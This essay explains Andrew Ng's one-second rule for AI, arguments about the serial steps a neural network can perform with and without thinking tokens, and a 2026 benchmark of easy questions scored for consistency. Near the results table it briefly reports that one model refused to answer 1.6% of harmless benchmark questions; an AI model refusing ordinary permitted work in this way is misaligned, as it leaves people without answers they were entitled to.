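# The One-Second Rule and the Measurement of General Reasoning in AI

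## What does the one-second rule say?

According to the one-second rule, if a typical person can do a mental task "with less than one second ...", people can probably automate it with artificial intelligence (AI) "either now or in the near future". The computer scientist Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, published this rule of thumb in a November 2016 Harvard Business Review article titled "What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now".

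The rule links how long a person needs for a task to whether a machine can do it. Researchers have since based tests of AI on this link. Whether the link holds also matters for judging how close AI is to general intelligence, which here means the ability to handle or learn the full range of cognitive tasks that people can.

Ng introduced the rule to limit what people expected of AI, as he explained in a talk at Stanford's business school on January 25, 2017. The Singju Post's *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* gives the full transcript. Baidu's product managers, who decide what a product should do, were struggling to understand what AI could do for them. Someone had told them to assume that it could do anything, and Ng admitted that even this advice had led to some progress. He thought the one-second rule was "a bit better", and some of the managers then looked for things they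 could do in under a second. Some readers still took the rule as a boast. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted it in *Deep Learning*, a critique from 2018, to show how far one prominent advocate had gone.

### The technology Ng had in mind

Ng was talking about supervised learning. A supervised-learning program takes an input, which Ng calls A, and returns an output, B. Nobody writes down the steps that lead from A to B. Engineers collect many examples in which each A already has the right B attached (the label), and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs come close to the labels. The program can then produce a B for an A that was not among the examples. At Stanford Ng gave these cases, among others:

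| Input A | Output B |
|---|---|
| An email | Spam or not spam |
| A picture | Which of 1,000 or more kinds of object it shows |
| An audio clip | A transcript of the speech |
| English text | A French translation |
| An advertisement and facts about a user | Whether the user will click |

His simplest worked example was the price of a house. With size as A and price as B, training means fitting a straight line, price = w × size + b, by looking for the values of w and b that bring the line closest to the recorded sales. A neural network connects many such simple units. One unit might use size and number of bedrooms to estimate the family that the house would suit. Another might use the zip code to estimate how walkable the area is, and a last unit would combine the results into a price. Engineers do not have to choose these intermediate quantities, because with enough pairs of A and B, training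 finds useful ones. "Deep learning" roughly means using neural networks.

Ng said at Stanford that this one idea produced almost all of AI's economic value at the time. In a later interview, CXOTalk's *Andrew Ng Explains Enterprise AI Strategy*, he put the share at 99% for the recent wave of AI.

Ng offered three reasons why AI advances fastest on tasks that people can already do. Human success proves that the task is possible, people can supply the labels for supervised learning, and engineers can ask a person how they reached an answer that the machine got wrong. None of these reasons is specific to one-second tasks, but quick tasks are especially easy to label. A person who needs a second per judgment could in principle label 3,600 examples in an hour.

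Ng came closer to an explanation in his online course AI for Everyone, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Andrew Ng's AI For Everyone* (2019) recommended to beginners. In a lecture reposted on Rumble as *What machine learning can and cannot do Part 5*, he told students that a project is more likely to work if the program has to learn a "simple concept" and plenty of data is available. He conceded that "simple concept" has no formal definition, but said that a conclusion a person can reach in less than a second, or a very small number of seconds, probably counts as one. The one-second limit is therefore a rough stand-in for simplicity. A different argument starts from the fixed number of steps that a neural network performs in one run.

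### Examples and caveats

The 2016 article gave three examples of valuable work that people do in under a second: examining security video for suspicious behavior, deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding and removing abusive posts online. Ng returned to the video example in remarks at a Wall Street Journal conference, transcribed in *AI is the New Electricity* (2017). He said that a guard watching a screen makes one quick judgment after another, so AI could probably take over much of the job.

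In March 2017 he told the same newspaper that one-second tasks were "a far cry from all work", but that people could do many jobs by stringing such tasks together. Data Science Central's *How to Put AI to Work* quotes the interview and adds its own candidates, including warehouse packers and air traffic controllers. The controllers are a doubtful example because they have to keep a plan for many aircraft in mind for minutes at a time, and that plan is not part of any list of separate reactions.

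Ng hedged the rule nearly every time he gave it. At Stanford he called it "imperfect" and said that it produced both false positives and false negatives. At the newspaper's conference he called it "highly imperfect". His wording also varied, with a limit of "at most" one second in one talk and less than a second in others, and "anything" sometimes became "almost anything". Other writers loosened the rule further. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) reports it as covering tasks that need "a few seconds of human judgement", but keeps the condition, missing from shorter versions, that the task must at its core only associate an A with a B. That condition describes what the AI of 2016 could do better than the exact number of seconds does.

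The largest caveat was the need for data. Baidu had trained its speech recognition on 50,000 hours of transcribed audio and its face recognition on 200 million images, when the largest academic studies used perhaps 15 million. In the course lecture, Ng illustrated the problem with an email from a customer who wants to return a toy because it arrived two days late and missed a niece's birthday. With a few thousand labeled emails, a team had a good chance of building a system that sorts such a message as a refund request, a shipping question or something else. Building a system that writes a sympathetic reply was much harder. Trained on 1,000 pairs of emails and replies, it might answer every customer with "Thank you for your email" or produce gibberish. Ng doubted that even 100,000 pairs would be enough.

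Some tasks that people do quickly were also hard for AI because data was difficult to collect. Ng taught in the same course that AI could locate other cars in a picture but could hardly tell what a person waving at a car wanted. Drivers often understand a cyclist's raised arm at a glance. But people gesture in so many ways that engineers could not easily collect enough examples, and a car that misreads a construction worker's signal is dangerous. Reading gestures is therefore a false positive for the rule, of the kind Ng had acknowledged at Stanford.

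The other caveat in the 2016 article was that a one-second task is usually part of a larger business process, and a company has to work out how the two connect. Ng later gave the example of a smartphone factory in the CXOTalk interview. Software can detect a scratch in a photograph of a phone, but someone still has to decide whether flagged phones go to a human inspector, back for repair or into the trash.

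### Three claims that people run together

Ng claimed that AI can probably automate short tasks. Many people infer that AI cannot automate long ones. A later generalization is that the longer a task takes a person, the harder it should be for AI. These claims need separate evidence, and any of them could be false while another is true.

Even if AI can do short tasks, it doesn't follow that it can't do long ones, and Ng himself gave a counterexample. At the end of the Stanford talk, someone in the audience asked about problems that take people much longer than a second. Ng answered that Amazon recommended books to him far better than his wife could. Choosing a book for someone you know well can take a good deal of thought, so it fails the one-second test. Amazon's software did it well because it could draw on more records of what he had browsed and read than any person could take in.

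He also described how engineers break a long task into short ones. In a self-driving car, one component estimates where the other cars are and another locates the pedestrians. Others predict where everything will be in five seconds, plan a path and turn the steering wheel. Some of these components came from supervised learning, and combining them was the part that took ingenuity.

Ng's teaching made it easy to infer, mistakenly, that AI cannot do tasks that take a person more than a second. In the course lecture he contrasted one-second tasks with writing a 50-page market analysis, which no person can do in a second and which, as far as he knew, no team in the world could get an AI system to do. That was a fair description of AI at the time, but it does not follow from the rule, which only identifies tasks AI can do. Even his talk of "false negatives" assumes that readers use the rule to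 exclude tasks as well as select them, since a false negative occurs only when a product manager rejects a feasible task because it takes a person too long.

The claim that human time measures difficulty is stronger still. Ng drew a single line, at one second, and his argument doesn't imply that a ten-hour task is harder for a machine than a ten-minute one. He later used the broader idea in slides for his fall 2025 Stanford course (*Lecture 8*), where he wrote that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, and about every 70 days for coding. Such figures are based on time horizons, the subject of Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*. A system's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the system is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%.

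### What Ng said about general intelligence

The one-second rule was never a forecast of general intelligence. Ng was publicly skeptical about general intelligence when he was promoting the rule, though he had not always been. TIME's *Andrew Ng* reports that in 2010 he proposed that Google train neural networks on vast amounts of data, and suggested that this could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He recalled being "quite bullish" about it even then.

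In a January 2017 talk at Stanford, Ng called AI "extremely limited" compared with human intelligence (Lynch, 2017). Lashinsky (2017), in *Yes, AI Will Kill Jobs. Humans Will Dream Up Better Ones*, reported after an onstage conversation that Ng found it inconceivable that computers could learn to think, given how little anyone knew about the brain. "Inconceivable" was Lashinsky's paraphrase, and Ng's quoted statements were milder. At Stanford he said he saw "no clear path" to sentient AI and did not know whether a breakthrough would take decades, hundreds of years or thousands. That summer, Zerega's *AI Weekly Musk and Zuck are missing the point* quoted him as also seeing no clear path for AI "to surpass human-level intelligence".

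Ng did not carefully distinguish sentience, the capacity to feel, from the ability to do every kind of mental work. His practical point in both cases was that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and that it distracted people from the jobs AI would soon displace.

Ng still thinks general intelligence is far off. In February 2026, he said it was "many decades away", according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (2026). He defined it as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, such as learning to drive a truck or writing a PhD thesis. He said companies that expect it sooner often use a less demanding definition. He has also proposed a test for it.

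### How the setting has changed

AI now routinely writes the kind of sympathetic email that Ng thought was out of reach, using technology closely related to what he described. A language model is a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. This is again a mapping from A to B, where A is the text so far and B is what comes next. The label is simply the next word in the text, so nobody has to collect 100,000 pairs of complaints and replies. To write a reply, the program predicts a word, adds it to the input and predicts again. A 50-page report takes many thousands of these steps, each of which is a small A-to-B task.

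Many language models now write intermediate text, called thinking or chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, to compare models with each other or with people.

At the end of 2026, AI systems write market reports and customer emails, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They do much of this work as agents, programs in which a model uses tools and acts over many steps. In mid-2026, the newsletter AI as Normal Technology wrote of "mounting evidence" that agents can keep making progress on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

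## Why might a second of thought mark a limit for machines?

The main argument for the one-second rule is older than the rule and is based on the speed of neurons. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and people can name a picture in about half a second, so the brain can't use a chain of more than about a hundred steps, each depending on the one before. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made this point in 1982. Feldman and colleagues later called it the hundred-step rule in *Computing with structured connectionist networks*, and noted that the best AI programs for such tasks needed millions of steps and were still much less general.

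The brain manages with so few steps because billions of neurons work at the same time. A deep neural network is similar in that the units in each layer work at the same time, while the layers run one after another. A network with 100 layers performs roughly 100 steps in sequence during a forward pass, which is one run from input to output. If a person can make a judgment in a second, a network of about that depth should be able to make it too, as long as it has enough units in each layer and each unit does about as much as a neuron.

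Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a bolder version of the argument in *Sequence to sequence learning with neural networks* (Sutskever, 2024), a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. He looked back at the hypothesis behind a decade of work, that a large network with ten layers can do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. Ten layers was the depth researchers could train when he began. At 100 steps a second, ten layers correspond to a tenth of a second, and Ng's full second would take about 100 layers.

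Object recognition fits the argument well. In an experiment reported in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), people were good at identifying objects in pictures shown for only 100 milliseconds. The networks of that time already rivaled the brain region that primates use for this task. But some pictures take longer. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) describes tests with "minimal images", fragments of a photograph so small that any further cut makes them unrecognizable. People needed far longer with these fragments to reach the accuracy they reached in 50 milliseconds with the whole object. The researchers suspect that the brain repeatedly compares the fragment with a stored model of the object. Such loops are compatible with the hundred-step limit, because each pass uses up steps. A network without loops needs a separate layer for each of those steps.

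### Quick judgments are cheap to label

Even if a suitable network exists, somebody has to pay for the labels to train it. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of the price. In the laboratory part of the experiment, each participant received $20 for naming the objects in 200 images, which took just under an hour. Each judgment therefore cost 10 cents and took about 18 seconds, even though most of the images were on screen for a quarter of a second or less. Participants also had to find the right name in a list of 50.

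At $20 an hour, a million quick labels cost $100,000. If each label took an hour, a million would cost $20 million, and more if the work needed an expert. In 2016 this difference alone could have made short tasks the natural place to start.

However, Mayo and colleagues warn that when several annotators have to agree quickly, hard images tend to drop out of the dataset. They found that nearly 90% of measured performance on ImageNet and ObjectNet, two widely used image collections, came from images that people find easy. A vision system could therefore score close to humans on a standard test partly because the test contained few images that people find hard.

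The labeling argument has become much weaker since 2016. Language models don't need people to label their training text, and developers can also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results without showing the model how to reach them. When a computer can check the final answer, a solution that takes an hour is no harder to label than one that takes a second.

### What one forward pass cannot compute

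A fixed number of layers that is enough for quick judgments may be too few for slow ones. Computer scientists have worked this out in detail for the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer updates what the network has computed for every token, using the results of the layer below. A longer text gives each layer more to process but does not add layers, so information can pass through only as many stages as the network has layers.

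This matters little when the parts of a problem are independent. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares a stack of easy Sudoku puzzles with a single hard one. A solver can fill in many squares of the easy puzzles at the same time, but each square in the hard puzzle depends on others, so extra processors don't help, even if the total amount of work is the same.

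Keeping track of five objects through a series of swaps is a simple case that researchers have studied closely. Suppose that cups A, B, C, D and E stand in a row:

- Swap positions 1 and 3, and the row becomes C B A D E.
- Swap positions 2 and 5, and it becomes C E A D B.
- Swap positions 1 and 2, and it becomes E C A D B.

A person updates the row after each swap, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 steps. A network can take fewer steps by combining the swaps in pairs. The first two swaps amount to one rearrangement of the row, the next two amount to another, and so on. The network can combine all the pairs at the same time, which leaves 500 rearrangements. A second round leaves 250, and ten rounds leave one. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked inside language models they had trained on this task and found that the models did combine rearrangements this way.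 Some models also used a shortcut, first working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. The researchers found no sign that any model went through the swaps one at a time.

Combining swaps in pairs saves many steps, but the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays fixed. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) states this limit formally. One forward pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates can compute "and", "or", "not" and whether a majority of their inputs are true. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer. Most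 computer scientists believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not, though nobody had proved it when the paper appeared. If they are right, no transformer can track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass, whatever its training. With only three objects, the task is in TC⁰.

The same limit applies to state-space models, a rival design that processes text by updating a kind of running memory. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) connects this limit to practical tasks such as evaluating code and following characters through a long story.

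But the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, and real inputs are finite. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how long an input a transformer of fixed depth can handle. With the right settings, a transformer with 32 layers could solve any problem of this kind for up to 107 items, and one with 80 layers could do so for about 440,000. Every four additional layers double the length. One pass does have a limit, but for many tasks it could lie far beyond what a person does in a second.

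Training does not always find those settings. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a version of the five-object problem in which each item was one of 60 possible rearrangements. Without thinking, a two-layer network kept track for about 8 items, a four-layer network for about 30, and an eight-layer network for about 110. The longest sequences had 128 items.

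### How thinking adds steps

Each thinking token takes another forward pass, which can start from what the model wrote down in earlier passes. In the cup example, the model can write down the row after every swap, so each pass has to carry out only one swap. Ten thousand swaps then need ten thousand passes, but none of them has to be deep.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much this helps, depending on how the amount of thinking grows with the length of the input, n:

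| Thinking tokens allowed | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory (in proportion to log n) |
| In proportion to n | Any process with a fixed number of states, including tracking five objects |
| Up to any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

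The last row covers most of what people mean by practical computation. These results describe what some transformer could do with suitable settings, under slightly idealized assumptions. They don't guarantee that training will produce such a model.

Experiments by He and colleagues directly show the effect of thinking. Their small transformers, trained to write the current arrangement after every item, answered correctly every time at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written arrangements with meaningless filler just before the answer, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing among 60 possibilities gives. Filler gives the network more tokens to process in parallel but carries no intermediate results from one pass to the next.

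They also tested Qwen3 models, openly available Chinese language models, on the same problem, described in words as a series of rotations of an object. Without thinking, no model scored above 3%, even with only four rotations. This part of the study is weaker evidence for the theory because the models did equally badly on variants that one pass could in principle solve. They had probably never learned to solve such problems without thinking.

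Removing the thinking also lowered the accuracy of open models on ordinary mathematics, by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition problems. On the easier set, MATH-500, the models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. Some of the loss may have come from forcing the models to answer in a situation they weren't trained for. But shuffling the sentences of the thinking, which is also unfamiliar to the models, barely lowered their accuracy, so unfamiliarity alone is not a good explanation.

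An older comparison, *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025), used easier puzzles in plain language. Each puzzle described three people standing in a line and swapping places, then asked whether one was to the left or right of another. Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, answered 82% of the questions correctly after one swap and 54% after two, which is close to guessing. When told to write out its reasoning, it scored between 72% and 90% for up to ten swaps. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from the same year, scored at least 96% without that instruction. The point at which a model needs to write out its reasoning therefore varies considerably between models.

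### How many steps is a second worth?

A rough calculation shows how far thinking could move the limit. The brain performs about 100 steps in sequence each second. If a model has 100 layers, it performs that many sequential steps for each token, so one token matches one second of human thought. Writing 10,000 thinking tokens would then take a million layer steps in sequence, which at the brain's rate would last 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours.

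The number of tokens is realistic. According to figures collected in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used an average of 4,600 tokens per answer on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) with its effort setting at 25, and 11,400 with the setting at 100. At one second per token, these answers would be worth about 77 minutes and a little over three hours of thought. Students get three hours for the exam's 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each, so for these problems the calculation overstates the human time by a factor of at least six.

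A transformer layer is not equivalent to a neural step, because each layer contains several operations that have to happen in order, and each of those breaks down into smaller ones. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed counting the longest chain of basic operations that a model can perform without writing anything a person could read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used this approach to calculate that one pass of Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B involves at most 21,235 sequential steps for a very long text. Nobody knows how many of those steps are useful.

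Biological neurons are also more complicated than artificial ones. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Sutskever for treating the two as equivalent. If a single neuron does the work of a small network, then a tenth of a second in the brain may correspond to many more than ten layers. This objection weakens the claim that ten layers are enough for anything a person can do in a fraction of a second, but it does not affect the theorems about fixed depth, which are not about brains.

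Not every thinking token moves a calculation forward. A model may repeat itself, check a result or try an approach that fails. If tokens were a good measure of mental effort, models should at least write more of them on questions that take people longer. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports such a correlation for questions about the best explanation of some facts, after controlling for question length. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used 50 items built around invented words, reports no general match, although one model, o4-mini, did write more on the items that took people longer.

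### Are slow images harder for machines?

If the serial-steps argument is right, images that people need longer to recognize should also be harder for a vision network. Mayo and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 4,771 images of household objects. They showed each image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, and then showed a meaningless pattern to interrupt further visual processing. Participants then chose the object from 50 names, with no time limit. Seven people saw each image at each duration, which produced 200,382 judgments. The researchers defined an image's minimum viewing time as the shortest duration at which at least half of the viewers got it right.

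Most of the vision models were much less accurate on images with a long minimum viewing time. People in the laboratory were nearly perfect even on the hardest images when they had 10 seconds. Making a model larger usually improved its results more on easy images than on hard ones. CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on pictures with captions, came closest to the human pattern.

The researchers also examined the layers of one 50-layer network. For images that people needed longer to recognize, the network tended to reach its answer in a later layer, as one would expect if slow images require more steps. The network also learned these images later in training, and smaller changes to them were enough to cause errors. Using all three measurements, the researchers could sort images into short, medium and long viewing times with 47.7% accuracy, which is better than chance. Much of what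 makes an image slow for people remains unexplained.

Participants could think for as long as they wanted after the image disappeared, so the experiment limited their viewing time but not their thinking time. It also provides little evidence about one second in particular. Five of the six durations were 250 milliseconds or less, and the models were already getting worse within that range. An image that most people missed at 250 milliseconds went into the 10-second group, even if half a second would have been enough. The result supports the view that difficulty for models increases gradually with the viewing time people need, at least for the vision models of 2023, but gives no reason to draw a line at one second.

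### How much can a model do without thinking?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, measured the limit for language models in December 2025. He gave them fairly easy competition mathematics problems and made them answer immediately, without thinking. He estimated each model's 50% time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate against the time humans need to solve the problems, a method the evaluation group METR had developed for longer tasks.

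For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released the month before, the result was about 3.5 minutes. The time horizon without thinking had been doubling roughly every nine months. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical AIME participant would need for each problem rather than timing people, so the 3.5 minutes could be off by a good deal. Even a figure ten times smaller would be 21 seconds, well over one second.

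By the hundred-step rule, 3.5 minutes of human thought is about 21,000 neural steps, while Llama 3.1 70B, a fairly large open model, has 80 layers. The gap probably has more to do with the way people do mathematics than with the power of each layer. A student reads the problem, writes down intermediate results and does the arithmetic digit by digit, while a network can recall a formula and work on several parts of the problem at once. Human time therefore overstates the number of steps the problem requires.

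Greenblatt also found that recent models did better when he repeated the problem several times or added irrelevant text, such as a count from 1 to 300, before the answer. The extra text gives the network more room for parallel work without adding layers. This may explain the improvement, or the text may merely change what sort of answer the model is likely to give, as small changes of wording often do.

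Deeper networks do not easily explain the trend. Researchers at Redwood Research reported in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) that the number of steps in one pass has grown slowly in open models over recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers. If the leading closed models are similar, their recent progress has come mainly from better use of their layers and from knowledge that makes some steps unnecessary.

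### Why thinking removes the limit

The serial-steps argument explains why recognizing images and speech were early successes of deep learning. People do these things in few steps, the networks of 2016 had enough layers to match them, and companies could afford to label the training data. The argument also explains why networks that had to answer immediately failed at long calculations where each result depended on the last. But it doesn't imply a cutoff of exactly one second. The cutoff depends on the network's depth, how much of the task it can do in parallel, and what it has learned. By 2025, the cutoff had reached minutes for some mathematics problems.

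Thinking removes the cutoff because the number of steps no longer depends on the number of layers. If a task needs a hundred times as many steps, the model can write a hundred times as many tokens. The remaining limits are the cost of those tokens, the amount of text the model can take in and the chance of a mistake. In the rotation test by He and colleagues, Qwen3-32B with full thinking was right 62% of the time with four rotations but only 29% with eight, even though each extra rotation only required looking up one more entry in a list in the prompt.

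## How well does AI do on tasks people find easy?

Two early benchmarks tested judgments that people make almost instantly. In ImageNet's yearly competition, programs had to name the main object in a photograph. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, they had to identify what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." A neural network first made fewer errors than a trained human labeler on the ImageNet task in 2015, and language models passed 90% on the Winograd sentences in 2019, so neither test is now useful for comparing the leading systems.

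AI still gets some easy questions wrong, but such questions have become harder to find. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 such questions assembled at Google. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

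People took about a minute per question, so the benchmark tests easy tasks but not strictly one-second ones. Many of the questions are still close to Ng's rule. Finding one letter on the neon sign and naming its color takes a second or two, and the question requires doing this five times.

### How the researchers chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues started with posts on X and Reddit showing silly mistakes by leading models. They sorted a pilot set of 500 questions into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects, putting a list in order or noticing that a supposed event never happened, and then wrote new questions for each ability. A question had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also had to fail it at least once in four attempts.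 The researchers applied this filter in May and June 2026, and 321 questions passed.

The researchers expanded each of these questions into a family of variants that changed the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture but kept the same kind of reasoning. In the neon-sign family, one variant asks for the color of every vowel in a phrase. As with the original questions, they kept a variant only if at least one model got it wrong, this time out of seven. They wanted to find out whether a model can do the task or only happens to cope with one wording. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) had already used natural variations of simple problems in this way in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*.

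Four people then answered each seed question with pen and paper, without a calculator, search engine or AI. On the 315 seeds with complete families, a single person was right only 80.3% of the time and took a median of 1.5 minutes, even though these were questions chosen for being easy. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the seed. They then audited the other 251 and threw out 115 more, nearly half, because of ambiguous wording or images, wrong reference answers and similar faults. Some of the AI mistakes that people share online may also come from faulty questions.

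After removing one variant from each remaining family, the researchers had 136 families of four questions. Of these, 79 include pictures and 57 use only text.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A system that is right 98% of the time still makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 uses. For many jobs, it matters whether a model gets an easy task right every time, and Kelly and colleagues designed their scoring to measure this. Each model made six rollouts, or independent attempts, at every question. If c of n rollouts are correct, the two basic measures are:

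- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), the probability that at least one of k rollouts succeeds
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), the probability that all k succeed

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. Both formulas are based on drawing k of the n recorded rollouts at random. Suppose a model got five of six rollouts right. A single draw succeeds with probability 5/6, so pass@1 is 83%. Any four draws must include a correct one, so pass@4 is 100%. All four are correct only if the one failure is among the two rollouts left over, which happens a third of the time, so pass^4 is 33%.

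| Correct rollouts out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |

The main score, family pass^4, is the probability that a model succeeds in all 16 draws across a family, four for each question. It is the product of the four questions' pass^4 values. A model that answers three questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six scores 33% for that family. If it got five out of six on all four questions, it would score about 1%.

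Family pass@4, the lenient counterpart, is the probability that at least one of the 16 draws succeeds, so a model can score 100% while failing three of the four questions every time.

### How the 18 models did

The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their family pass^4 averaged only 86%. These are the results for those five and three others, with each model at its highest tested level of thinking:

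| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | Four attempts at one question (pass^4) | All 16 attempts in a family (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
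| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Small differences on single attempts become large ones on the family measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one attempt and by 29.4 points on 16 attempts. Part of this gap is unrelated to ability, because Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its rollouts, which lowered its score on the family measure by 4.4 points.

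Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks and mostly fail to use it consistently. They base this on family pass@4, which was at least 99.3% for each of the top 12 models. That is weak support because the measure is so easy to satisfy, and the best model's figures suggest that its failures are consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on one attempt, 97.9% when one success in four was enough and 97.5% when all four had to succeed. These numbers would be much further apart if it failed at random. Astra got roughly 11 of the 544 questions wrong almost every time and nearly all the others right every time. If those 11 questions were in different families, they would explain its whole shortfall on the family measure, which is about ten families.

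The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was much more erratic. Its pass@4 was 83.6% and its pass^4 was 52.6%, so it answered many questions correctly on some attempts but not others. Across all 18 models, consistent failures and erratic ones each made up about half of the shortfall. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer can correct erratic failures, but not consistent ones.

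Different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with failures in 78 of 108 rollouts. The other three questions in the family together produced only 11 failures. The researchers checked this family by hand and found its logic consistent and its answers unambiguous. But the human raters answered only seed questions, so nobody knows whether people find that variant as easy as its seed.

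### What the selection does to the scores

The benchmark includes only questions that some model had failed, so the scores do not estimate how often AI fails on easy tasks. If each of the five models gets a question right 99.9% of the time, the chance of any failure in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, so the question will almost certainly be excluded. If each gets it right 95% of the time, it has a 64% chance of staying in. Most questions that AI handles well therefore never reached the benchmark, and the best models' real error rate on everyday easy questions is probably much lower than 2% to 4%.

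The researchers picked questions that GPT-5.5 or its contemporaries had failed, and 16 of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after they had finished collecting questions. This makes the benchmark fairer to the new models, but it also exaggerates how fast AI has improved. GPT-5.5 was right on 84.5% of single attempts, against 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Only part of that gain is real, because a newer model with different weaknesses would score higher on these questions even if it were no more capable overall.

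Google is still collecting questions this way. It launched the benchmark with a three-week public hackathon offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

### Are people more reliable?

A single human rater was right 90.8% of the time on the 136 seed questions that were kept. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher, at 97.8%, but on all 544 questions, including variants the raters never saw. The comparison also favors people, because seeds were kept only if at least three of four people had solved them, which raised the human score, and only if some model had failed them, which lowered Astra's.

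The models still do well when they and people answer the same seeds. Gemini 4 Carbon had a pass^4 of 95.6% on the seeds, so it was more likely to get a question right four times in a row than a person was to get it right once. Based on the averages Kelly and colleagues give, the 18 models together were right on about 90% of single attempts at the seeds, about as often as a person working alone.

The human score of 90.8% is not comparable to the models' 86% on the family measure, because the raters did not have to repeat anything. A person with a 90.8% chance of getting each question right, making mistakes independently, would get all four questions in a family right 68% of the time, with one try at each. How well people would do on the family measure is unknown.

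A reviewer attributed all 50 wrong human answers on the final seeds to the raters rather than the questions. In the larger set, three of four people named a real treaty when a question asked about an event that had never happened. On another question, three of four left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. People understand such tasks but still make mistakes, particularly without tools.

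People and models also struggle with different kinds of questions. People were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions, at 76%, and most accurate on vision, at 84%. The models averaged 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions and 83% on vision. Kelly and colleagues ranked 19 narrower categories by human accuracy and by model accuracy and found a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost always solved it. This pattern, in which reasoning is easier for machines than perception, is known as Moravec's paradox.

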